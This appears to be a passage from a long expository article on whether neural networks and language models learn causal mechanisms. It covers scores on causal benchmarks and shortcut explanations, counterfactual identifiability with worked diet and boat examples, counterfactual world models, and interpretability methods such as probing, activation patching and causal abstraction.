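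Language models can make some of this knowledge usable. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had a small language model turn a written scale of stroke severity into a causal model that a computer could run. It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it added one variable at a time, and in 20 when it wrote the whole program at once. Astorga and colleagues distinguish knowing the mechanisms from reasoning with them, and say that language models struggle with the reasoning even when a question states every rule. Training on simulated systems with meaningless variable names improved their models' answers to causal questions about unfamiliar medical material. The two kinds of pretraining may therefore complement each other, with text supplying facts and simulations giving practice in using them.

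The sceptical view takes its name from *Causal Parrots* (2023), in which Matej Zečević and colleagues argue that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal statements from their training data. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) argue formally that neither predicting the next word nor rewarding correct answers can distinguish causal reasoning from reasoning by correlation when both lead to the same output. They conclude that neither form of training provides any information about interventions.

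The premise is right, but the conclusion is too strong, because training does carry information about interventions wherever text reports their results. In the drug example, the survival rate is 74% when estimated from correlation and 25% in a trial. Training would penalise a model that predicted 74% in an article about the trial.

The harder case is a dataset that nobody has written about. A model can borrow a graph for it from similar cases. For the diet records, its training text might include the claim that vegetables affect blood pressure through sodium. But front-door adjustment also requires certain arrows to be absent from the graph, such as one from the hidden factor to sodium. Text is likely to be better evidence for including an arrow than for leaving one out, because authors mostly write about effects that somebody has found and probably state much less often that an effect or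 a confounder is absent.

A language model that acts can also collect new evidence. Chang and Geng prove that an agent's action counts as an intervention on a variable if the agent chooses the action independently of the variable's usual causes. A program that changes a setting at random and records the result satisfies this condition.

### Scores on causal benchmarks

Frontier models now do very well on some causal benchmarks. CLadder, from 2023, generates yes-or-no questions from a causal graph and some probabilities. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 71% on a new set of these questions, while GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 94.7%. The paper also reports tests on CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. *METER* (2026) tests models on questions about causes, interventions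 and counterfactuals in a given text, and Chang and Geng use scenarios from the CausalT5K benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | Simple classifier: 87% |
| CLadder | GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | Simple classifier: 87% |
| CausalT5K | GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | |
| *METER*, causes stated in the text | Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | People: 95.8% |
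| *METER*, counterfactuals | Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 72.5% | People: 91.0% |
| CounterBench | GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 52.1% | Simple classifier: 79% |

Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the low scores may already be out of date.

The simple classifier in the table is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Clarke and colleagues trained it on CLadder questions using only surface features, such as question length, the presence of certain words and which number was larger. In many CLadder questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer. GPT-5.5 did equally well on new and published questions, so it had not simply memorised the published ones. But the new questions came from the same generator and contain the same patterns, so GPT-5.5 could still have relied on those patterns.

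When Clarke and colleagues then removed the background and the graph from the questions, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A sensible reader who is told nothing about confounders might also compare the two probabilities, so this small drop is limited evidence of a shortcut. When the researchers removed probabilities that the calculation needs, making correct calculation impossible, accuracy was still 11 to 21 points above chance. General knowledge about the stories could explain some of that. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

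They conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies in their training data. They cannot confirm this for closed models, but they show that such exposure would be enough. Four smaller models' scores rose from 52–64% to above 94% after training on 16,000 published examples.

The CounterBench result fits that explanation, because every GPT model scored between 48% and 53%. But these scores come from a single prompt that asked for a one-word answer. It is odd that a model that can reason before answering does no better than chance when a random forest gets 79%, so the prompt or the format may be partly responsible.

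Errors on CausalT5K suggest that models sometimes fail to use causal knowledge they have. GPT-5.2 made about 50 errors. It corrected about a quarter of them after feedback about the outcome alone, and 78% after criticism of its causal reasoning.

### Checking the assumptions on a new dataset

An analyst who uses a pretrained causal network accepts its simulator's assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, the noise and how common hidden confounders are. The analyst can test some of these assumptions. If the simulator uses additive noise, the analyst can fit Y as a function of X, check whether the leftover variation is independent of X, then repeat with X and Y swapped. If the check fails in both directions, either the noise is not additive or there is a hidden confounder. If it succeeds in both, as it would for the Gumbel pair, the data do not determine the causal direction.

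No such test can establish that the data record every confounder, as Stith and colleagues acknowledge. The analyst can instead run networks trained on different simulators on the same data. On the diet records, one network might return 0.375 with high confidence while another returns a wide range of values, which would show that the first network's confidence came from its simulator. Bynum and colleagues suggest a related check of whether the possible answers concentrate around one value, given the data and the chosen prior.

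Asking a language model for a causal graph is safer than asking it for an effect, because the graph at least makes the assumptions explicit, so people can dispute them. The analyst can look up the evidence for each arrow, ask experts about each missing arrow, and use Pearl's do-calculus to work out whether the graph identifies the effect.

The strongest check is an experiment. If researchers assigned 400 randomly chosen people to eat many vegetables, and they all did so, the standard error of their rate of high blood pressure would be about 0.025, which is small enough to distinguish 0.469 from 0.375. This trial would also answer the original question, so there would be little need for the network. But in a dataset with hundreds of possible treatments, researchers could run trials on a random sample of them and use the network's errors there to judge how far to trust it on the rest.

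## What success on counterfactual tests shows

A trial of the two diets in the blood pressure example would measure how common high blood pressure is under each diet. It would not show whether a particular participant, who ate few vegetables and had high blood pressure, would have been healthy on the other diet. People ask counterfactual questions like this when they investigate a crash, judge a past decision or work out what a robot should have done. Researchers now test networks on such questions. A good score is stronger evidence that a network has learned the mechanisms behind its data if a wrong model would be unlikely to get the same score.

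### How to compute a counterfactual

As in the earlier drug example, we use Pearl's standard method. We infer the unobserved noise from what actually happened, change the action while keeping the noise the same, and then recompute the outcome.

Suppose a boat's engine moves it east by a metres in one minute and a hidden current moves it another ε metres, so its final position is Y = a + ε. With a = 10, the boat ends up 13 metres east, so the current added 3 metres. With a = 4 and the same current, it would have ended up 7 metres east. If currents average out to zero, the best prediction before setting off at a = 4 would have been 4 metres. That is a prediction about an intervention, made without using the current inferred from this trip.

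When several values of the noise could have produced the outcome, we keep all of them, weighted by their probabilities. In the diet example, 78 people in every 256 eat few vegetables and have high blood pressure. Of these, 48 would have it on either diet and 30 only on their current diet, so the chance that eating more vegetables would have prevented a given case is 30/78, or 38%.

That calculation requires the true mechanisms. Suppose researchers have only the ordinary records and a perfect trial of both diets. The trial shows that 120 people in 256 would have high blood pressure if everybody ate many vegetables. According to the records, 54 of them already eat many vegetables, so the other 66 must be among the 112 who eat few. Of those 112, 78 have high blood pressure now, but neither the records nor the trial shows how many of the 66 are among them. The overlap could be from 32 to 66,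 so eating many vegetables could have prevented 12 to 46 of the 78 cases, or 15% to 59%.

Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, explain by counting why experiments can fail to determine a counterfactual probability. The proportions of the four possible responses to a yes-or-no cause must add up to one, which leaves three unknowns. Experiments supply only two numbers: the rate of the outcome under each value of the cause. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives a complete account of which counterfactual probabilities experiments can determine.

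### Two mechanisms that no experiment can separate

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) describes a simple pair of mechanisms with this problem. Let U be a hidden disturbance that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under action a, the outcome is Y(a) = U. Under action a′, there are two possibilities:

- **Copying:** Y(a′) = U
- **Reversing:** Y(a′) = 1 − U

If U is uniform between 0 and 1, so is 1 − U. Under either mechanism, an experimenter who repeats action a many times will see outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the same is true for action a′. But suppose someone took action a and observed 0.2. Then U was 0.2, so the outcome under a′ would have been 0.2 if the mechanism copies U and 0.8 if it reverses U.

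More data would only give more precise estimates of the two uniform distributions, and both mechanisms produce those distributions. Distinguishing the mechanisms requires the outcomes of both actions for the same value of U, and no single trial shows both. A larger network would not help either, since it could represent both mechanisms equally well.

A more accurate generative model would not settle the counterfactuals either. Such a model might draw a number n uniformly from 0 to 1 and output n for both actions, or output n for a and 1 − n for a′. The two versions give different counterfactuals but fit any data equally well, because they generate the same data with the same probabilities. *Counterfactual World Models* proves this more generally. If a generator turns noise into outcomes reversibly, we can relabel the noise separately for each action without changing its distribution. This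 can change the counterfactuals without changing any prediction.

Someone with no reason to prefer copying or reversing could always answer ½, which is halfway between the two candidates and minimizes the worst-case squared error over the two mechanisms. But ½ is also the best guess for someone who never saw the outcome, so observing it doesn't help without a further assumption.

### When the disturbance is a separate force

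*Counterfactual World Models* adds an assumption from physics, which is that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, as an engine and a current do. A world model trained on ordinary experience can then answer the question by shifting the observed outcome:

counterfactual outcome ≈ observed outcome + prediction for a′ − prediction for a

For the boat, this gives 13 + 4 − 10 = 7. The difference between the two predictions is the effect of changing the engine setting, and the observed outcome already includes the effect of the current. The method needs no retraining and no examples of the same event under two actions.

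The shift is exact if the effects of the engine and the current simply add. But a faster boat reaches different water, where the current may be different. Suppose the current gets 10% stronger for every metre the boat moves east. Running the engine 1 metre per second faster for one second takes the boat about 1.05 metres further if the current starts at 1 metre per second eastward, and about 0.95 metres further if it starts at 1 metre per second westward. The shift uses the average of 1 metre, so it is wrong by about 0.05 metres. Over a tenth of a second, the distances are about 0.1005 and 0.0995 metres, so the error is about 0.0005 metres. The error is 100 times smaller, while the distance the current carries the boat is only 10 times smaller.

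The general bound has the same form. Let h be the duration, and suppose that everything beyond the separate effects of the two forces has a typical size of at most Ch². Then the typical error of the shift is at most 2Ch². If different disturbances lead to clearly different outcomes, the share of the disturbance's variance that the shift leaves unexplained falls in proportion to h². No method with the same information can achieve a faster rate for all such systems. Because C depends on the machine, an engineer cannot tell from the bound alone whether a tenth of a second is short enough for a particular machine.

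The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a container of moving liquid. Hidden disturbances, such as a miscalibrated motor, altered the outcomes. The world models worked from images. The researchers knew the true counterfactuals because a simulator can replay an event with a different action. The percentages are the share of the variance in those counterfactuals that each method explained. A negative figure means the method did worse than always guessing the average.

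| Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| World model alone | 38–46% |
| Perfect simulator that does not use the observed outcome | 49–51% |
| Repeating the observed outcome | 7–44% |
| Shift based on the outcome of a different event | −15% to 6% |
| Shift based on the right outcome | 86–96% |

The size of the improvement partly reflects the design of the tasks. The researchers set the disturbances to account for about half of the variance, so even a perfect simulator scored only about 50% without the outcome. But the method failed when given outcomes from other events, which is good evidence that it used information about the specific event.

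The highest scores also required labelled examples, which the researchers used to train a second network to estimate quantities such as joint angles from the image features. Without those labels, the shift explained 73–94%. On a fifth task, with an underwater vehicle, it reached 90–94% only with sixteen times as much data.

Better counterfactuals also led to better choices. Given the outcome of one attempt, a planner had to choose an action that would have reached a goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35–69% of events when it used the shifted predictions. A planner that had the perfect simulator but not the observed outcome succeeded in 14–23%.

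### Where the shift fails

A worn motor that delivers only part of each command scales the movement rather than adding a separate force. Suppose such motors deliver the full command on average, but this one delivers 80%. A command of 10 moves the robot 8 units, 2 fewer than predicted. Applying the same shift of −2 to a command of −10 gives −12, but the true answer is −8. A model that ignored the outcome would have predicted −10, so using the observation doubled the error. With a fault of this kind in the robot hand, the ordinary world model explained 41–42% of the variance, and the shifted version scored about −12%.

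The shift also works poorly when objects collide, because a small disturbance can determine whether a robot touches a block. On one such task, it did worse than ignoring the outcome, even with exact averages from the simulator. It also failed on raw pixels, where adding the difference between two average images left a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving it.

*Counterfactual World Models* measures the problem with a ratio. It divides the variance, across disturbances, in the effect of changing the action by the variance in the outcome under the new action. The shift is exact when the ratio is 0 and worse than ignoring the outcome when the ratio is above 1. In the reversing mechanism, changing the action adds 1 − 2U, which has a variance of 1/3, and the outcome has a variance of 1/12, so the ratio is 4. For a simulated boat, the ratio was 0.08 when the shortest waves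 in the current were five boat lengths long and 0.49 when they were 1.25 boat lengths long.

Ordinary data can expose some of the bad cases, such as worn motors, where outcomes are more spread out under larger commands. But ordinary data cannot show that the ratio is small, since copying and reversing produce the same data but have ratios of 0 and 4. Evidence for a small ratio has to come from knowing how the disturbance enters the system, from a simulator, or from trying two actions while the same disturbance lasts.

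### Other assumptions that settle the answer

If an outcome is a single number that always increases with a single noise variable, each case keeps its percentile when the action changes. An outcome of 0.2 under action a is at the 20th percentile, so its counterfactual is the 20th percentile under the other action, which is also 0.2. This assumption therefore rules out reversing but not copying.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the equivalent is a "no harm" assumption. In the diet example, it would mean that vegetables never give anybody high blood pressure. Of the people who eat few vegetables now, 78 have high blood pressure and 66 would have it on the other diet. Under the assumption, those 66 must all be among the 78, so vegetables would have prevented exactly 12 of the 78 cases, or 15%. This figure agrees with both the records and the trial, but the true figure is 38%, because vegetables do harm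 some people in the example. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) notes that no trial can measure the quantity that a no-harm assumption sets to zero.

A weaker assumption is that each mechanism is invertible, meaning we could calculate the noise from the outcome if we knew the mechanism. This is not enough, because copying and reversing are both invertible. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* that there are even more possibilities with several outcomes, because rotating Gaussian noise changes the counterfactuals but not the noise's distribution. They also require the mechanism to turn noise into outcomes with the smallest possible total squared movement, which makes the answer unique for a given noise distribution.

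Another option is to put the outcomes in order and require each one to increase with its own noise variable when the earlier ones are held fixed. Chen and Du (2025) prove in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* that, under suitable conditions, all such "triangular monotonic" models that fit the data give the same answer to every counterfactual question, even if their noise variables differ.

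| Assumption | Counterfactual answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action and noise add | Shift by the difference in averages | Noise may scale the action |
| One outcome that increases with one noise variable | Same percentile | The action may change the order of cases |
| Invertible mechanism, nothing more | Not settled | Copying and reversing both qualify |
| Several ordered outcomes, each increasing with its own noise | Same percentile at each step | Another order may give another answer |
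| Smallest total movement from noise to outcomes | Unique | It can depend on the assumed noise distribution |

Extra measurements can test some of these assumptions. Suppose a sensor shows whether U is below ½ before anyone acts. Under a′, the cases with low U will have outcomes below ½ if the mechanism copies and above ½ if it reverses, so an ordinary experiment can now distinguish the two mechanisms. The experiment still could not rule out a mechanism that reverses the order within each half.

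Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026), in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, turn this idea into a general test. The test requires an extra measurement that is related to the hidden noise but does not directly affect the outcome. They applied it to a trial in which 1,054 patients with HIV received either one drug or two. The outcomes were counts of two kinds of immune cell after 20 weeks, and the extra measurements were the same counts before treatment.

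Three models passed, two of them triangular monotonic with different orders and one based on smallest movement. The test firmly rejected a fourth model that fitted the overall results of both treatments but matched patients to outcomes in reverse along one direction. It also rejected rotations of 30 degrees or more, but not rotations of up to 10 degrees, so it could miss small errors. The three models that passed gave similar answers, all predicting that the second drug would raise one cell count in almost every patient and barely change the other. If the assumption about the earlier measurements holds, a doctor could therefore use that prediction without knowing which of the three models was right.

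### How much a passed test should count

We can treat a passed test as evidence in the usual way, by asking how likely the result would be under each explanation. Suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that a network has learned the right mechanism, and that otherwise it relies on a shortcut. A network with the right mechanism passes a certain test 95% of the time. If a network with a shortcut passes with probability q, then after a pass

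P(right mechanism) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × q)

| Chance that a shortcut passes | Probability of the right mechanism after a pass |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.89 |

These inputs are invented, but they show why a score means little until we know what a model could score by using a shortcut. For instance, a simple classifier scored 87% on the language model benchmark CLadder using only surface features.

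Repeating a weak test can help. Seven independent passes on the test that shortcuts pass 60% of the time would raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.91. But if one shortcut works on all seven tests, the seven passes provide little more evidence than one.

Some rivals would pass any number of tests. Suppose that 0.1 of the 0.7 probability initially given to the rivals belongs to a model that agrees with the right one on every possible test, as copying and reversing agree in every experiment when nothing else is recorded. Even if testing eliminates all the other rivals, the probability of the right mechanism can only rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. Raising it further requires knowledge from outside the tests, such as how a motor works.

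A good score also may not support everything a model's designers hope to show. In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) added a module with a learned causal graph to existing world models. They changed part of a simulated scene, recomputed what would happen next and tested whether each model could pick the right result from a set of candidates. In one test with three bodies under gravity, the module raised the share of right choices from 11% to 41%.

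This is a large improvement in prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the graph is correct. The module's training can use the simulator's true variables, which could account for some of the gain. The theorem that the module finds the true graph also assumes that training has aligned the module's internal variables with the simulator's.

### Known answers and plausible answers

Ding and colleagues could score their models against known answers because they had a simulator. For real events, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, so researchers often judge whether an answer looks right. A model with the wrong mechanism can easily pass that test.

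Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show this in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* In one recording, a car with a camera approaches a junction, and a red car then comes out of a side street. They ask what the camera would have recorded if its car had accelerated. The usual method gives a world model the video up to the junction and the new action. The model has no information about the red car, so it produces a smooth, realistic video without it. When the researchers replayed the same scene in a driving simulator with the new action, the red car still appeared.

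Zhang and colleagues found this problem in both of the driving models they tested, although developers of such models often advertise counterfactual prediction. They recovered many of the missing events by projecting what the camera recorded into the new viewpoint and letting the unaltered model fill in the rest. Their test covers only short periods, in which the other drivers follow a fixed script and do not react.

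*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the same requirement for robots. To show what would have happened with a different grasp, a model must keep the object's mass and friction the same. Two realistic videos do not isolate the effect of the grasp if the object is lighter in one of them. When nobody can verify the assumptions behind an answer, the team recommends that the model report a range of answers or how sensitive its answer is to those assumptions.

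Researchers who work with real photographs sometimes check counterfactuals for consistency, as De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues do. Typical rules are that changing nothing should return the original image, and that making a change and then undoing it should restore it. Many bad models fail these checks, but reversing would pass because it turns 0.2 into 0.8 and then back into 0.2. The generated chest X-rays discussed earlier are also hard to check, because nobody has the X-ray that the same patient would have had from the other side.

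A simulator has definite counterfactuals because a programmer decided how its random numbers affect each outcome. One programmer could write the copying mechanism and another the reversing one, and both programs would match the same real experiments. A network that does well on one of them has learned that program's counterfactuals, which may differ from the real ones. Physics gives us good reasons to think the program is right for currents and motors, but we know much less about the decisions of other drivers.

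### When success on interventions is enough

For many purposes, it does not matter which of two experimentally indistinguishable mechanisms is right. Someone choosing between a and a′ for the next attempt faces the same distribution of outcomes whether the mechanism copies or reverses, so the best choice is the same. Similarly, a doctor choosing a treatment for the next patient needs to predict how each treatment affects patients with the same recorded characteristics. Knowing what would have happened to earlier patients under a different treatment helps only if it improves that prediction.

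If a network correctly predicts the results of many new interventions, that is strong evidence that we can rely on it for decisions about similar interventions. The tests have to be varied enough that a shortcut would probably fail some of them, and they should include the kinds of change expected in use. The robust-agents theorem supports this view, since it shows that an agent that decides well under a wide enough range of interventions must encode a causal model of what affects its score.

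Even a method that uses counterfactuals may not need the right ones. An agent that learns by trial and error has to separate good decisions from good luck. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing what happened with a model's estimate of what other actions would have produced under the same luck. Several causal models can fit the same environment, and the paper proves that any one of them is enough for the agent's updates to point in the right direction on average.

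For example, suppose the outcome in the copying and reversing mechanisms is a reward, and an agent compares action a with action a′. The estimated difference in reward is always 0 if the agent's model copies, and 2U − 1 if it reverses. The second estimate varies from −1 to 1 but also averages 0. This noise means the agent with the reversing model may need more attempts to learn, but it does not learn to prefer the wrong action.

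An accident investigator, by contrast, needs to know whether earlier braking would have prevented one particular crash, and two models that agree on every experiment can give opposite answers to that question. The same problem arises when a patient asks whether eating more vegetables would have prevented their high blood pressure. From the records and the trial in the diet example, a doctor could say only that the probability is between 15% and 59%, or exactly 15% if vegetables never cause high blood pressure in anyone.

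## What looking inside the network can add

Researchers can read every number a neural network computes, then run it again on the same input with one of those numbers changed and see how the output differs. With this access, they might hope to determine what the network has learned by inspecting it.

Someone inspecting a network would have to answer two separate questions: which internal states cause its output, and whether the computation they perform matches the mechanism that produced the data. In the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals, an internal value that records the hospital does cause the diagnosis, but a metal token on a scan doesn't cause pneumonia. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) builds this distinction into its mathematics and does not assume that the concepts people read off a network are the factors that generated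 its data.

### Two networks with the same answers

Psychologists sometimes show children two pairs of symbols and ask whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. For two squares followed by a star and a moon, the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two small systems that solve this task. The stepwise system works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The direct system computes the answer from all four symbols at once. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use that result.

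The two systems give the same answer to every possible input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. Researchers have three main ways to look inside a network.

A linear probe is a predictor trained to estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal values. A probe trained to detect whether the first pair matches would be right every time in both systems.

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the state from another input. Suppose we run both systems on the squares, star and moon, but replace the result for the first pair with one from an unmatched pair. The stepwise system now compares "unmatched" with "unmatched" and answers yes, while the direct system still answers no. Patching distinguishes two systems whose outputs are otherwise identical, and it shows that the direct system doesn't use the information the probe found.

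Causal abstraction extends this to whole algorithms. A researcher writes an algorithm as a small causal model, maps each of its variables to part of the network, makes matching changes in both and compares the outputs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the share of changes that have the same effect in both measures how well the algorithm describes the network. With the obvious mapping, the stepwise algorithm would score 100% on the stepwise system and less on the direct one.

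Trained networks are harder to map. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that the weights of a network trained on this task give no insight into whether it uses the stepwise algorithm. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found no match between the algorithm's variables and groups of neurons. The researchers found a match after they rotated the coordinates so that each variable corresponded to directions across many neurons. Distributed alignment search, the usual method for finding such a rotation, trains the rotation so that patches change the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

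### Catching a shortcut from inside

The network described earlier has one module for a digit's shape and one for its colour. On images in which shape and colour agree, it gives the same answers as a network that uses shape alone. An auditor who has only such images therefore cannot detect the shortcut from the network's accuracy.

Shape contributes 1.10 to the score for the network's answer and colour contributes 1.73, a total of 2.83. If the auditor patches in the shape score from an image with the opposite label, the total falls to 0.64 and the answer stays the same. Patching in the colour score instead brings the total to −0.64 and flips the answer. The auditor has found that colour outweighs shape without an image in which they conflict.

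Most networks don't have labelled modules, so an auditor would have to patch many parts, find the ones that change the answer and then work out what they respond to. This takes a lot of work, but it can reveal a cue that nobody thought to vary in a behavioural test.

Internal evidence can also help predict behaviour. Geiger and colleagues cite work on language models by Huang and colleagues (2025), which used tasks such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers. Locating the relevant causal variables inside a model helped predict how it would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in another currency. The orbit experiments are another example, since readouts showed that two networks with good forecasts differed in which quantities they represented most precisely.

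### What a probe or a patch can support

A probe can find information that the network never uses, as in the direct system, and researchers can overlook information that it does use. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to classify its inputs by two features, one easy and one hard. It classified new inputs perfectly by both, yet in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A researcher looking for the largest patterns would find the easy feature and could miss the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on both tasks looked very similar inside to networks trained only on the easy task, and very different from those trained only on the hard one.

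In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues consider a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from one layer, that layer contains information about refusal. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusals on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the same change will work against new tricks for getting round refusals.

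They argue that researchers should state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they mean and which rival explanations their evidence leaves open. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. Some of those claims may not have been meant that strongly, because the study graded verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

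Neel Nanda and others prefer to judge interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a practice task supports a conclusion about the real task only if it rules out explanations that predict success in practice but failure on the real task. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. Their reply seems strong when safety depends on unfamiliar cases. Practical success may be enough for only adjusting a model's tone on familiar prompts.

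### Patches that create unnatural states

The colour patch put the network in a state that none of the auditor's images produced, with shape favouring one label and colour the other. This did not make the result misleading, because the network just adds the two scores. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) build a small network in which a similar patch is misleading.

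The network assigns inputs to class A or class B. It answers A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. One of these units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

from four earlier values. Natural A inputs give (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and natural B inputs give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 for all of them.

A researcher now applies a common kind of patch, adding the difference between the average A state and the average B state, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a B state. The state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit's value rises to 0.5, and the answer flips to A. The flip came entirely from a unit that is inactive for every natural input, so the experiment does not show how the network normally recognises A, even though it seems to. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the flip disappeared.

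Grant and colleagues also tested three popular intervention methods on language models, and all three moved internal states away from natural ones. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. As a partial remedy, they penalised unnatural states while training the mapping for a language model with seven billion parameters. A small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. They warn that this reduces the risk of hidden routes but doesn't eliminate it.

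### The mapping is an assumption

Patching distinguished the stepwise system from the direct one, but a flexible enough mapping between the algorithm and the system removes the distinction. The direct system has no part that stores whether the second pair match. We can still define that variable as whether the system's result for the first pair equals its final answer. Changing a variable of the algorithm may then require rewriting several of the system's rules at once. If we allow such changes, the direct system counts as implementing the stepwise algorithm.

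Much more generally, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if mappings can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it solves. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, such as every layer preserving all the information in the input and the network being large enough for the algorithm to fit. The mapping can then, in effect, carry out the algorithm itself, by computing the algorithm's answer and selecting an internal state that produces it.

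One test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm first determines the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, it matched language models perfectly on test examples even when the models were untrained and had random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model.

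That result favours linear mappings, but they can mislead too. Suppose a language model stores a number g, which is −3 if a sentence is about a man and 3 if it is about a woman. Only a second number, n, determines whether the next verb is plural. The verb is plural if n is above 0, and n is −1 for both sentences. A researcher patches the sum g + n from the woman's sentence into the man's, which sets the sum to 2 and leaves the difference g − n at −2. This makes n equal to 2, so the model writes "are" instead of "is". The patch makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

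In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a mapping of this kind in a real language model. They also studied how the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers. A plausible algorithm carries a one when the last digits sum to more than 9. Rotations could not locate this carry in the model, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could. For example, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

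They then deleted the two directions that the mapping used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it apparently did not need them. This is strong evidence against the mapping, but not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The geometry also gave reason to doubt the mapping. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas the two could be aligned in a control task where the model did use the feature.

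Geiger and colleagues see a parallel between the 2025 proof and Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents. Both results show that a system that behaves in a certain way must contain a certain structure under some mapping, but neither restricts the mapping or shows how the system represents anything. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the mapping is complicated, because the mapping lets researchers control the network, but they add that such a claim may explain little. The algorithm is a useful guide to how the network handles new inputs only if it corresponds to states the network uses when it generalises.

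### Many explanations of one network

Even with simple tests and complete access, several explanations can still fit the evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that produce the behaviour of interest, because a list of separate features doesn't show how the network combines them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. Each of these could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started with two rival algorithms and looked for ways to map them onto the network. They found 159 perfect mappings,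 including some for each algorithm.

In further tests, fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one such mapping. Larger networks had more explanations, and training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but usually more than one remained. These were toy networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

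Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. This matters for anyone who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses, though it may not matter for someone who only wants to control the network, since changes based on several different explanations could work.

### Why inspection cannot rule out other worlds

Even if better methods solved all these problems and we understood a trained network completely, we could say which mechanism it had learned, but not whether its training data had ruled out other mechanisms.

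The two coin worlds produce the same observations, so a given training procedure is equally likely to produce any particular network in either world. We might open a trained network and find a clear mechanism from X to Y, confirmed by every patch. We would have been just as likely to find it if Y caused X, so the finding gives no evidence about which world we are in.

Finding the same structure in several networks doesn't show that it is causally correct, because networks trained on the same data with the same assumptions can all contain the same wrong arrow. In a small simulation, Zaghw and colleagues changed concepts in one network and transferred the changes to a separately trained network, with approximately the same effects. That is good evidence that a structure is not an accident of one training run.

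If the training data included experiments in which somebody set X, the two worlds would produce different data, and the networks could differ too. The experimental results would then be enough to establish the causal direction without looking inside a network.

Inspection can still suggest which experiment to run. If patching showed that a network predicts blood pressure from diet through an internal estimate of sodium, a doctor could hypothesize that diet affects blood pressure through sodium. To test this, the doctor would have to change people's sodium intake and measure their blood pressure.
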